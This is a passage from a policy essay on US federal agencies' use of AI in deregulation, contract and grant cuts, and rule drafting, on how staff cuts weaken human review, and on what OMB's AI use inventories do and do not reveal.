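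The government-wide estimate supports the higher totals. DOGE wanted to remove about 100,000 rules, and the Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, a supportive article, estimates that reviewing that many would take 3.6 million hours. That is 36 hours per rule, or about 2,000 working years. At 2.4 hours per rule, the total would be about 130 working years.

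On these figures, a reviewer has about 72 minutes to check the AI's research on a section and choose what to keep, and another 72 minutes for the proposal, the comments and the final rule combined. That might be enough for a short, familiar provision. But DOGE also reported that HUD completed its 1,083 sections in under two weeks. At 72 minutes each, that would have taken sixteen people working full time. Five people would have had about 22 minutes per section.

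FedScoop treats the fall from 36 hours to 2.4 as the time to analyse more than 100,000 comments, although the slide presents it as the total for all stages. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour baseline was wildly wrong, because comment review often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly. The baseline looks more plausible if DOGE was averaging over sections. At 10 hours per section, a rule with fifty sections would take 500 hours, which is weeks of work for a small team. With AI, the same rule would get 10 hours, or about a third of a second for each of 100,000 comments, so staff would have to rely on the AI's summaries.

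### When review counts as deciding

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that people must participate substantively in rulemaking because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to deliberate and give their own reasons. An agency that relies on a language model should also have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it tested the results and why it trusts them. Courts already require such explanations for mathematical models, and one federal appeals court has insisted that responsibility for policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer."

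By this standard, an official who approves a repeal after a glance has not decided anything. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that such rubber-stamping may be unrealistic, and quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that human lawyers and policy experts would still have substantial work to do. In SweetREX's workflow, lawyers rewrite the AI's drafts.

A court might struggle to tell whether an official weighed a recommended repeal or simply accepted it, though, because a well-edited repeal may look the same either way. Judges usually assess the published reasons and the evidence behind them, and are reluctant to question officials about how they made up their minds, so they are better at catching bad reasons than a lack of deliberation. Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", but Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met that standard.

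Public comments raise a similar problem. Agencies have long had other people summarise these comments. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces. Software that does the same job faster seems harmless by comparison.

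SweetREX, however, first recommends a deletion and later summarises the public's objections to it. If the AI has misread a statute, it may also misjudge a comment pointing out the error. The lawyers who select arguments for the final rule then start from the AI's groupings. Ascher and Lewis note that an agency can breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed" summaries. Lawyers could guard against this with little extra work by reading a random sample of the original comments.

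SweetREX's recommendation becomes the decision when a reviewer agrees without checking it. To learn how often that happened, a monitor would need at least the number of recommendations staff reversed, which FedScoop and WIRED do not report. A low reversal rate would still be ambiguous, because the recommendations might have been good.

### Who writes the prompt

People at DOGE decided a great deal earlier, when they wrote the AI's instructions. One slide refers to more than 8,000 words of prompts. Another is headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", but HUD withheld its contents. A small change in that threshold could have moved hundreds of sections from one column to the other. Much of the influence that policy staff lost would then have passed to the people who wrote the prompts, which is closer to Davidson's concentration of power among a few people than to a loss of power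 by everyone.

The public cannot read most of those instructions. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in July 2026 that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents about the project. In several cases, HUD cited the exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations and described the material as a "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the exemption exists so officials can speak frankly to one another, and that computers "are not entitled to candor".

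Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw more of a case for secrecy. He told WIRED that officials often need several prompts to work through a problem, and he considered much of that process deliberative. This is a fair point about rough drafts, but a final prompt that an agency runs on all its regulations works much like a staff manual, and US law already requires agencies to publish staff instructions that affect the public.

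WIRED also reported that no US law requires the government to disclose when it uses AI to make rules, and HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list SweetREX. Commercial contracts may add to the secrecy. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment warned that procurement rules favour quick transactions, often without the thorough transparency audits that rulemaking would call for.

Langmack has since become executive director of deregulation AI at OMB, according to his LinkedIn profile. This adds to the conflict between OMB's roles, because it also reviews the resulting regulations through OIRA.

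### What happened to the plan

DOGE hoped to review about 200,000 federal regulations across the whole government and remove half of them within months, according to its presentation of 1 July 2025. Agencies were to complete their lists by 1 September, draft proposals that month and issue final rules in November and December, Fox Business reported in *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. DOGE wanted to "relaunch America" on 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

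The target of eliminating half of all federal regulations suggests how DOGE expected the reviews to turn out. According to The Western Journal's *DOGE Unleashes AI to Dismantle 200K Regulations*, the presentation estimated that the law requires only 38% of federal regulations. To meet the target, agencies could keep only about another 12% on their merits, so they would have to eliminate about four in five of the rules that no statute requires. DOGE set that expectation before most agencies had reviewed any of those rules.

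DOGE also reported early successes, including "decisions" on 1,083 sections at HUD, and said that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than a thousand. But the HUD decisions were spreadsheet entries that did not themselves repeal any rules, and DOGE did not say how many rules its claim about the bureau covered. The White House replied that it had approved no single plan (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, 2025), and HUD called its process "far from final".

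DOGE expected a flood of proposals in autumn 2025, but it had yet to appear when Ascher and Lewis wrote about it some months later. It is not publicly known whether HUD has rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. A person familiar with the released files told FedScoop that it was impossible to tell from the files or from the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules. HUD did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool.

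Counting repeals would not show SweetREX's influence either, because the administration also cuts rules without AI. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity credited the administration with lowering regulatory costs by about $100 billion even without AI. To attribute a repeal to SweetREX, someone would need the spreadsheet row behind it and evidence that staff would otherwise have left the rule alone.

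The evidence from the Department of Veterans Affairs is firmer. According to Democracy Forward, the department's records confirm that it used AI to repeal guidance documents that did not fit the administration's agenda. Agencies can generally withdraw guidance without public comment, so staff review may be the only check before a withdrawal takes effect.

The administration has sometimes skipped public comment for full regulations too. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes repeated cases, including an executive order loosening water-flow limits on showerheads. Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law expert at the University of Michigan, told the Post that such efforts generally "don't stick." SweetREX makes this shortcut easier because it drafts a direct final rule alongside every proposal. The guide reserves direct final rules for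 uncontroversial changes but leaves staff to recommend which changes qualify.

How courts will treat AI-assisted repeals is uncertain. The Conference Board thought in 2025 that a purely internal search for rules to repeal would probably survive a challenge, but that AI analysis of comments might not if the agency couldn't explain how the system had decided which comments were significant. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, Americans for Prosperity Foundation praises AI as a way to find duplicated or unauthorised rules, but accepts that a court could throw out a final rule over even a minor error.

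By August 2026, several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former federal officials were still warning that courts might overturn the resulting rules.

### Drafting rules at the transport department

The Department of Transportation has gone further towards having AI write new rules. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff in December, a presenter said that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to OIRA in 30 days. According to the meeting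 notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. In the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the regulations. Two of the administration's senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

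At the department's demonstration, a person chose the subject and Gemini wrote the text, whereas SweetREX recommends which rules to remove. An official who has already decided what a rule should require can have a model draft the text and still be the one making the decision. The reported facts therefore do not quite support the critics who argued in Tech Policy Press that the department would let language models make the decisions.

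Officials often settle what a rule requires while they are drafting it. A rule on pipeline safety has to specify how often operators inspect the pipe, which pipes are exempt and what counts as a leak. If Gemini fills in these details and nobody reconsiders them, it has made part of the policy. After the demonstration, one employee thought the staff's future job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading can catch a wrong citation, but it takes knowledge of pipelines to notice that the draft allows too much time between inspections.

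## Staff cuts and the human check inside the administration

An official who knows pipelines can notice that a drafted rule allows too much time between inspections. That helps only if the official still works at the agency, has time to read the draft and is willing to object. Governments relied on their staff in this way long before AI. Officials interpret vague rules, catch errors, raise objections, talk to reporters and occasionally refuse orders. The HUD employee who described SweetREX's legal mistakes to the Washington Post was part of this check.

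### Discretion as a safeguard and as a problem

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other front-line staff effectively make public policy. Legislators write rules for typical cases, but many cases are not typical, and staff rarely have the time or money to treat everyone as the rules intend. A caseworker decides which applicants to ask for another document and which missed appointments to forgive. Thousands of such choices add up to the policy that people experience. A government that wants to do something harsh or unlawful therefore needs many people to go along with it.

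An official's refusal seldom stops a determined government, but it can change the outcome. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned rather than ask a court to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor. Other officials signed the request. By then the dispute was public, and the judge dismissed the case permanently, although the government had asked to keep the option of reviving it.

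The same discretion lets officials act on prejudice or obstruct a lawful policy. Registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A 2007 study of US asylum decisions, *Refugee Roulette*, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 5%. Lipsky described overloaded staff who favoured easy clients and fell back on stereotypes. Elected leaders can also fairly complain when officials stall a lawful policy.

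Software could make decisions more consistent and therefore easier to test. But a bad prompt can do more harm than a biased caseworker because it affects every case at once rather than one caseload. Officials' discretion is therefore easier to defend as protection against bad instructions from above than as a way to get ordinary decisions right.

### How far staffing fell

The civilian workforce of 22 major federal agencies shrank by 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The agencies hired 127,000 people while about 378,000 left, and the losses were very uneven.

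| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| General Services Administration | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% |
| Housing and Urban Development | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30.5% |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Agriculture | 91,047 | 74,956 | −17.7% |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
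| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

The total has barely changed since. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, publishes its own count in *Workforce Changes*, which shows that the workforce was 258,108 smaller in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, although some of the defence figures are incomplete.

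AI directly explains little of this fall in staff numbers. GAO found that 83% of those who left had resigned or retired, including about 129,000 who took deferred resignation, which let them stop work and stay on full pay until an agreed leaving date. Formal layoffs accounted for only about 2%, so officials did not select most of the people who left, with or without AI. Agency leaders may have let them go more readily because they expected AI to fill the gaps, but GAO's categories show only how people left.

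Offers to leave voluntarily tend to attract people who are close to a pension or have a good job waiting, and they are often experienced. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, describes a "hemorrhage of experts" that is worse than the fall in total numbers. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that overall departures were back to about their usual rate in 2026, but that federal lawyers were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. SweetREX's workflow depends on lawyers to catch what policy staff miss.

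Agencies replaced about 20,600 of the people who took deferred resignation, according to an analysis covered by Newhouse (2026) in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that, on the same analysis, agencies had not replaced around 85% of those who left. The administration sees this as evidence of a lasting saving. It also means that most of those officials' work has either disappeared or passed to colleagues, contractors and software.

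### When AI helped choose the cuts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE's team at the Department of Veterans Affairs. By his second day he had built an AI tool to identify contracts the department could do without, which it labelled "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica obtained the code and the list of more than 2,000 contracts the tool had flagged.

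The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then assessed whether the work directly supported patient care or whether the department's own staff could do it. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. It also flagged internet services because they were several steps removed from patients. It recommended cancelling one contract even though it had extracted none of the required details. ProPublica found that this contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

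A current model could read whole contracts and would make far fewer of these mistakes, but the instructions would still be a problem. Lavingia thought one passage in the prompt probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Every correction ProPublica found in the prompt dealt with contracts the tool had wrongly left unflagged.

Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the department said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The cancellation figures give some support to these claims. By June 2025 the department had cancelled a total of nearly 600 contracts, so even if all of them were on the list, staff had kept at least two-thirds of the flagged contracts. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list. Lavingia also said that staff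 had corrected the wrong values.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Many employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, staff had to defend a contract in one sentence of at most 255 characters, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to respond. Members of Congress did not get a clear account either. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had listed.

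At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and writing, DOGE staff used ChatGPT to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. The acting chair reviewed the results and told them that many of ChatGPT's explanations "mischaracterized" the grants, according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that sued over the cuts. But he wrote that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects." The termination notices went out in April 2025 bearing the acting chair's signature.

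A federal judge ruled the terminations unlawful in May 2026 and permanently blocked them. They covered more than $100 million in grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", the Free Speech Center reported. The acting chair knew enough to spot the errors but lacked the power, or perhaps the will, to stop the cuts. His objection still had some value because it gave the court a written record.

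The best-known story about AI and federal jobs has the least evidence behind it. In February 2025, OPM emailed federal workers asking for about five bullet points on what each had done that week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* says three sources told NBC News that a language model would read the replies and determine whose work was essential. Elon Musk, who was leading DOGE, denied that a language model would process the replies, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*.

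Several agencies told staff not to reply to the "five bullets" emails. OPM instructed agency leaders to review the responses themselves and consider why some staff had not answered. In July the new OPM director, Scott Kupor, described the use of AI on the emails as "very light" and probably limited to summaries, according to FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*. Kupor had been in the job for two weeks and sounded unsure, so his account does not settle what happened in February. FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers* reports that OPM ended the exercise in August. No documented dismissal was based on an AI reading of these emails, and outsiders cannot assess the AI's errors without seeing its outputs.

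### AI as the replacement for staff

The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and buys technology for other agencies, dismissed more than 1,000 people in February 2025. A few weeks later, about 1,500 of its workers had access to a new chatbot, GSAi. In *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, Nolan (2025) suggested that the tool could be a way to justify the firings.

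The agency had started work on the chatbot months earlier, however, and DOGE only sped up the release. Staff could use it to draft emails, summarise text and write code. It was reportedly bland, and one employee called it "about as good as an intern". FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* reports that, according to an official, the tool was not meant for official decisions and the agency measured its success by adoption, not by hours or workers saved. The agency had adopted AI but delegated almost nothing to it, and a chatbot of that quality could not have done the work of a thousand people.

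Leaders of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, have presented AI as a way to cope with staff cuts they had already made. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. In October 2026 its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of its remaining staff (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed. Many of the new hires may not stay long enough to become experts, since Haddad found that 821 of the 822 tax examiners hired by August were on temporary or fixed-term contracts.

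An agency can also replace people without dismissing anyone. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that veterans department officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process disability claims. Yet the department hired six claims examiners between January and August, compared with the usual 1,000 or so, and about 2,600 had left since the start of 2025. If claims keep arriving at the same rate, either veterans will wait longer or software will have to do more of the work. A congresswoman said that some employees were already reporting incorrect information from the claims software. Her account is second-hand and gives no error rate, but fewer examiners are left to catch any errors.

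In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, which had lost more than a sixth of its staff, said the cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the AI loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is one official's judgment and not a measurement. But officials have an incentive to say that people are checking the AI, so an admission that they cannot keep doing so deserves more weight than the usual assurances.

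### The specialists who would have tested the systems

Most officials who review AI outputs are experts in benefits or tax, not in AI. They rely on colleagues who can test a system before it goes live and notice when a supplier's update changes its behaviour. The Biden administration began a drive to recruit these specialists in late 2023. It expected to hire about 250 by the summer of 2024 and planned 500 more by September 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Their duties included testing models, monitoring AI projects and understanding the legal consequences of misuse.

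Many of the new AI specialists were still on probation when the cuts began. Probation can last up to three years in some agencies, and managers can dismiss probationary staff more easily. Brookings considers it unclear how many of the specialists the government lost this way. GAO counted nearly 6,700 probationary dismissals across all occupations in 2025 but did not count AI staff separately. Other specialists may have taken deferred resignation. The General Services Administration also closed 18F, a unit of 90 to 100 technologists who helped other agencies build and buy software.

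Agencies are also recruiting fewer people with AI skills. They advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of job. The Trump administration has launched the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. The program may supply good engineers, but specialists who stay only two years will not know how an office made its decisions before it had AI.

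Brookings is mainly concerned that a shortage of talent will slow adoption. Human influence would suffer more if adoption continued without the specialists. Among the AI uses that agencies had fully deployed and that had information on who built them, outside contractors helped to develop 72%. An agency without its own experts has to rely on the supplier's word that a system works. Heckman (2026) reported in *‘A team without a game plan.’ IRS staff displaced from their jobs* that the IRS has also cut about 1,400 IT jobs. The people affected were still employed in November 2026 but did not know what they would do next.

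### Can the remaining reviewers catch errors?

Fully staffed offices may not be good at checking AI either. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask. A nominal human check then makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. Green wanted agencies to show, before deploying a system, that the proposed oversight works.

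Several experiments from 2025 support Green's doubts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral advice, they favoured no racial group. When the AI was severely biased, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases.

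Training doesn't reliably stop people from being misled by AI errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only sound advice. The trial was small, but the doctors knew the subject and were free to ignore the advice.

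Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which had probably made them wary of algorithms. The result also does not show whether civil servants check advice from either source well enough.

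All these experiments used artificial cases, and participants risked little by disagreeing. Real reviewers have a backlog, a manager and perhaps a rule that objections need written reasons, but they also see the same system for months and can learn where it goes wrong. Even so, the experiments support Green's demand for proof that reviewers catch errors.

If reviewers caught few errors before 2025, losing a quarter of them may have made little difference to accuracy, which weakens the case against the staff cuts. But officials who rarely catch subtle errors can still recognise an outrageous instruction, and the experiments did not test whether people would refuse one.

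### How to tell whether the check has weakened

An auditor could plant errors in an agency's AI recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 200 old cases with known answers, including 20 in which the AI's recommendation is wrong. One office has lost a third of its reviewers and the other almost none. If they performed equally well before the cuts, but the first now catches eight errors and the second sixteen, that would be good evidence that the cuts weakened review. If both catch sixteen, the concern about the cuts is misplaced, at least for that kind of error.

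Planted errors avoid the ambiguity of a low reversal rate. The auditor would also want to know how many minutes reviewers spend on each case, how often appeals succeed, and what happened after staff objected in writing. The last matters because in cases like the humanities grants, the reviewer caught the errors and the cuts still went ahead.

The cuts offer a rough natural experiment because people volunteered to leave, so similar offices lost very different shares of their staff, with many departures around the end of September 2025. An office that lost its best people might already have had other problems, so the auditor would need test results from before the departures, but few agencies are likely to have tested their reviewers then.

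Researchers would also need staffing figures for each office, and the executive controls most of these figures. On 1 December 2026, OPM said it had disabled public access to two workforce dashboards as a precaution while it reviewed the underlying data (Heckman 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website*). GAO can ask agencies directly, but two of the 24 it asked for 2025 figures did not provide them. One was the US Agency for International Development, which had shrunk from 4,895 employees to 258.

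## What governments report about their AI use and what outsiders can measure

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI use cases, which are the main public record of AI in the American government. Because the agencies compile these inventories themselves, the inventories allow a partial test of the premise that an organization under-reports the drawbacks of an activity it benefits from.

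The first Trump administration introduced the inventories by executive order in 2020, and Congress required them by law in 2022. That requirement lasts only through 2027, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. After that, only the executive branch's own rules will require the inventories, and it can withdraw those rules.

### One memo for adoption and safeguards

The current rules come from M-25-21, a memo that OMB issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, OMB orders agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and appoint a chief AI officer to champion their AI goals.

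The same memo sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any noncompliant system. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

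Each agency's chief AI officer promotes adoption, keeps the inventory and oversees compliance. The officer can also waive a safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver needs a written justification, a yearly renewal and a public summary. Every agency therefore has the same conflict as OMB between promoting AI and policing it. The person who reviews the impact assessment also works for the agency, so the agency is monitoring itself, although the memo calls the review independent.

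Combining the roles has practical advantages. Someone who helps every office adopt AI will know which systems exist, and a chief AI officer who wants the programme to last has a reason to prevent scandals. But the public has little recourse if the officer is too lenient, because OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public.

### What the 2025 inventory counted

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which agencies labelled high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 105% growth since 2024, while Brookings reports 69%. Both figures are correct, but they are calculated from different versions of the 2024 inventory.

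| | 2024 list, as of 17 December 2024 | 2024 list, as of 23 January 2025 | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 37 | 41 | 41 or 56 |
| Uses | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses with a risk label | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Growth in uses from this version to 2025 | 105% | 69% | |

The December version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) did not include the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation or the National Credit Union Administration, all of which reported late. Justice alone added 240 uses, 124 of them with a risk label. The 69% figure is better because it includes these agencies in both years.

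The number of agencies also varies between accounts. Brookings found 41 that documented individual uses, whereas Government Executive counted 56 that submitted something. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) probably explains the difference. It requires agencies to notify OMB even if they use no AI, and lets them report common commercial tools in bulk, so 15 agencies may have reported without listing any individual uses.

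Even 69% overstates how fast AI use grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase across the government was about 51%.

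Use cases also vary in size. The Department of Justice merges entries when several of its offices use the same commercial tool for the same purpose. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory could list one of those chatbots as a single entry, just as it could an experiment by three researchers.

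Many listed uses were not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of OMB's file, found 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 still in preparation and 314 that agencies had retired. The remaining 338 entries gave no stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, which matches AI Analytics' tally if those 338 are counted as active. Only 29% of all entries clearly describe AI in full operation.

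The inventory therefore gives a rough measure of adoption but very little information about delegation. On OMB's form, agencies report what problem the AI addresses, what it produces and who built it, but not how many decisions it affects or how often staff reject its output. An agency could answer every question honestly without revealing whether its officers or its software decide cases.

### The principal basis test

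The high-impact label comes closest to identifying delegation. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The Biden administration's broader test covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome.

The benefits office's AI system, which ranks claims by the likelihood of fraud, would have met the old test because the ranking significantly influences which claimants officers investigate. Under the new test, the office could argue that the principal basis for refusing a claim is the file, which officers read before each refusal. A critic could reply that the ranking is still the principal basis for opening the investigation, so the result depends on which decision the office chooses to look at.

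OMB tries to limit such arguments by listing 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including fraud detection, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and the hiring and firing of federal staff. An official can rebut the presumption with a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Counting them as high-impact would raise the high-impact share of the inventory from 12.3% to 15.4%, close to the 16.5% that carried a risk label in 2024.

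Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified these exceptions by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI played any part in the decision.

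Friedler's test would be harder to evade, but it would cover many tools. If a tool that puts a claimant's documents in date order needs the same assessment as one that recommends refusal, an agency will have less time to examine the second. A narrower test can be sensible if agencies use evidence to apply it. But M-25-21 doesn't require them to measure how heavily officers rely on an output before deciding that it is not a principal basis for a decision. The experiments in which recruiters and doctors followed faulty AI advice suggest that an official's assurance is weak evidence of how heavily officers rely on an output.

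Agencies may also have read the test more narrowly than OMB wrote it. The memo refers to "a principal basis", so a decision can have several. Brookings describes the test as whether AI is "the" principal basis. An agency that reads it as Brookings does could exclude a risk score because the officer also considers an interview. OMB also says that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

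### Who kept the label

If agencies had used the new test mainly to escape the safeguards, many uses with a risk label in 2024 should have lost it in 2025. Brookings checked this by matching more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses with a risk label in 2024, 175 (about 85%) kept one and 32 lost it. Eight others gained the label.

This is the best evidence against wholesale evasion of the rules, but 144 of the 351 uses with a risk label in the 2024 inventory have no known counterpart. Agencies may have retired or renamed some, and others probably disappeared with the offices that ran them. The US Agency for International Development, for example, had given 17 of its uses a risk label before the administration dismantled it.

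Nine of the 32 uses that lost the label were for law enforcement at the Justice Department. The downgraded tools included some that sort threats reported to FBI field offices or support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency cited the principal basis test as its reason.

Agencies also differ widely in how they apply the "high impact" label. Veterans Affairs gave it to 215 of its 367 uses. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of its 447, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the department had downgraded several systems it once considered risky. Some of the difference arises because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while the health department does more research, funding and regulation.

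The difference in work does not explain every case. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a health department tool that scans grant applications for conflicts with the administration's policies. The tool had no high-impact label, although an applicant whose proposal it flags could lose funding. A system that Veterans Affairs is developing to assess the suicide risk of people who call its crisis line also lacked the label. Sanders and Schneier accept that agencies could run such systems responsibly, but they object that the entries, often a single sentence, give readers no way to judge whether agencies do.

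### Blank answers

Agencies have to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for every high-impact use they have fully deployed. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85% of these uses. A reader can't tell from a blank answer whether the agency skipped the safeguard or applied it and didn't fill in the form.

AI Analytics found that agencies had answered the question about appeals for only 128 of the 445 high-impact uses. Many of the blanks are legitimate because uses still in preparation are exempt from the questions. But of the 128 uses with answers, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16. They said that one was in progress for 78 and that an appeal process did not apply to the other 34.

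OMB compiled the inventory less than two weeks after the deadline for the safeguards, so some agencies may simply have been late. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified Justice and Homeland Security as two of the late agencies. Other agencies added detail to their inventories around the deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses.

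Homeland Security published its update in July 2026. FedScoop found that the department had filled in most of the missing risk information, but had also retired some uses and changed others so that they no longer counted as deployed. The department no longer has to answer the risk questions for a use that moves back to the pilot stage, and that use may also be exempt from the safeguards. Someone would have to visit the offices or read the usage logs to find out whether officers stopped relying on those systems, as OMB intended, or the department avoided the rule by changing only the wording.

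### Systems that never reach the list

The law allows the largest gaps. Intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory of their AI uses or apply the safeguards. The Defense Department must apply the safeguards to high-impact AI outside its national security systems but does not have to list its uses. GAO left the department out when it checked agencies' inventories for a 2025 study of generative AI.

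OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. The 20 include writing first drafts, summarising long reports and prioritising incoming emails. Listing every instance would be impractical, but these uses can affect decisions. An official who reads only an AI summary of a 300-page report sees only the findings the software selected, and thousands of such selections could shift a department's policy while appearing as a single entry on a form.

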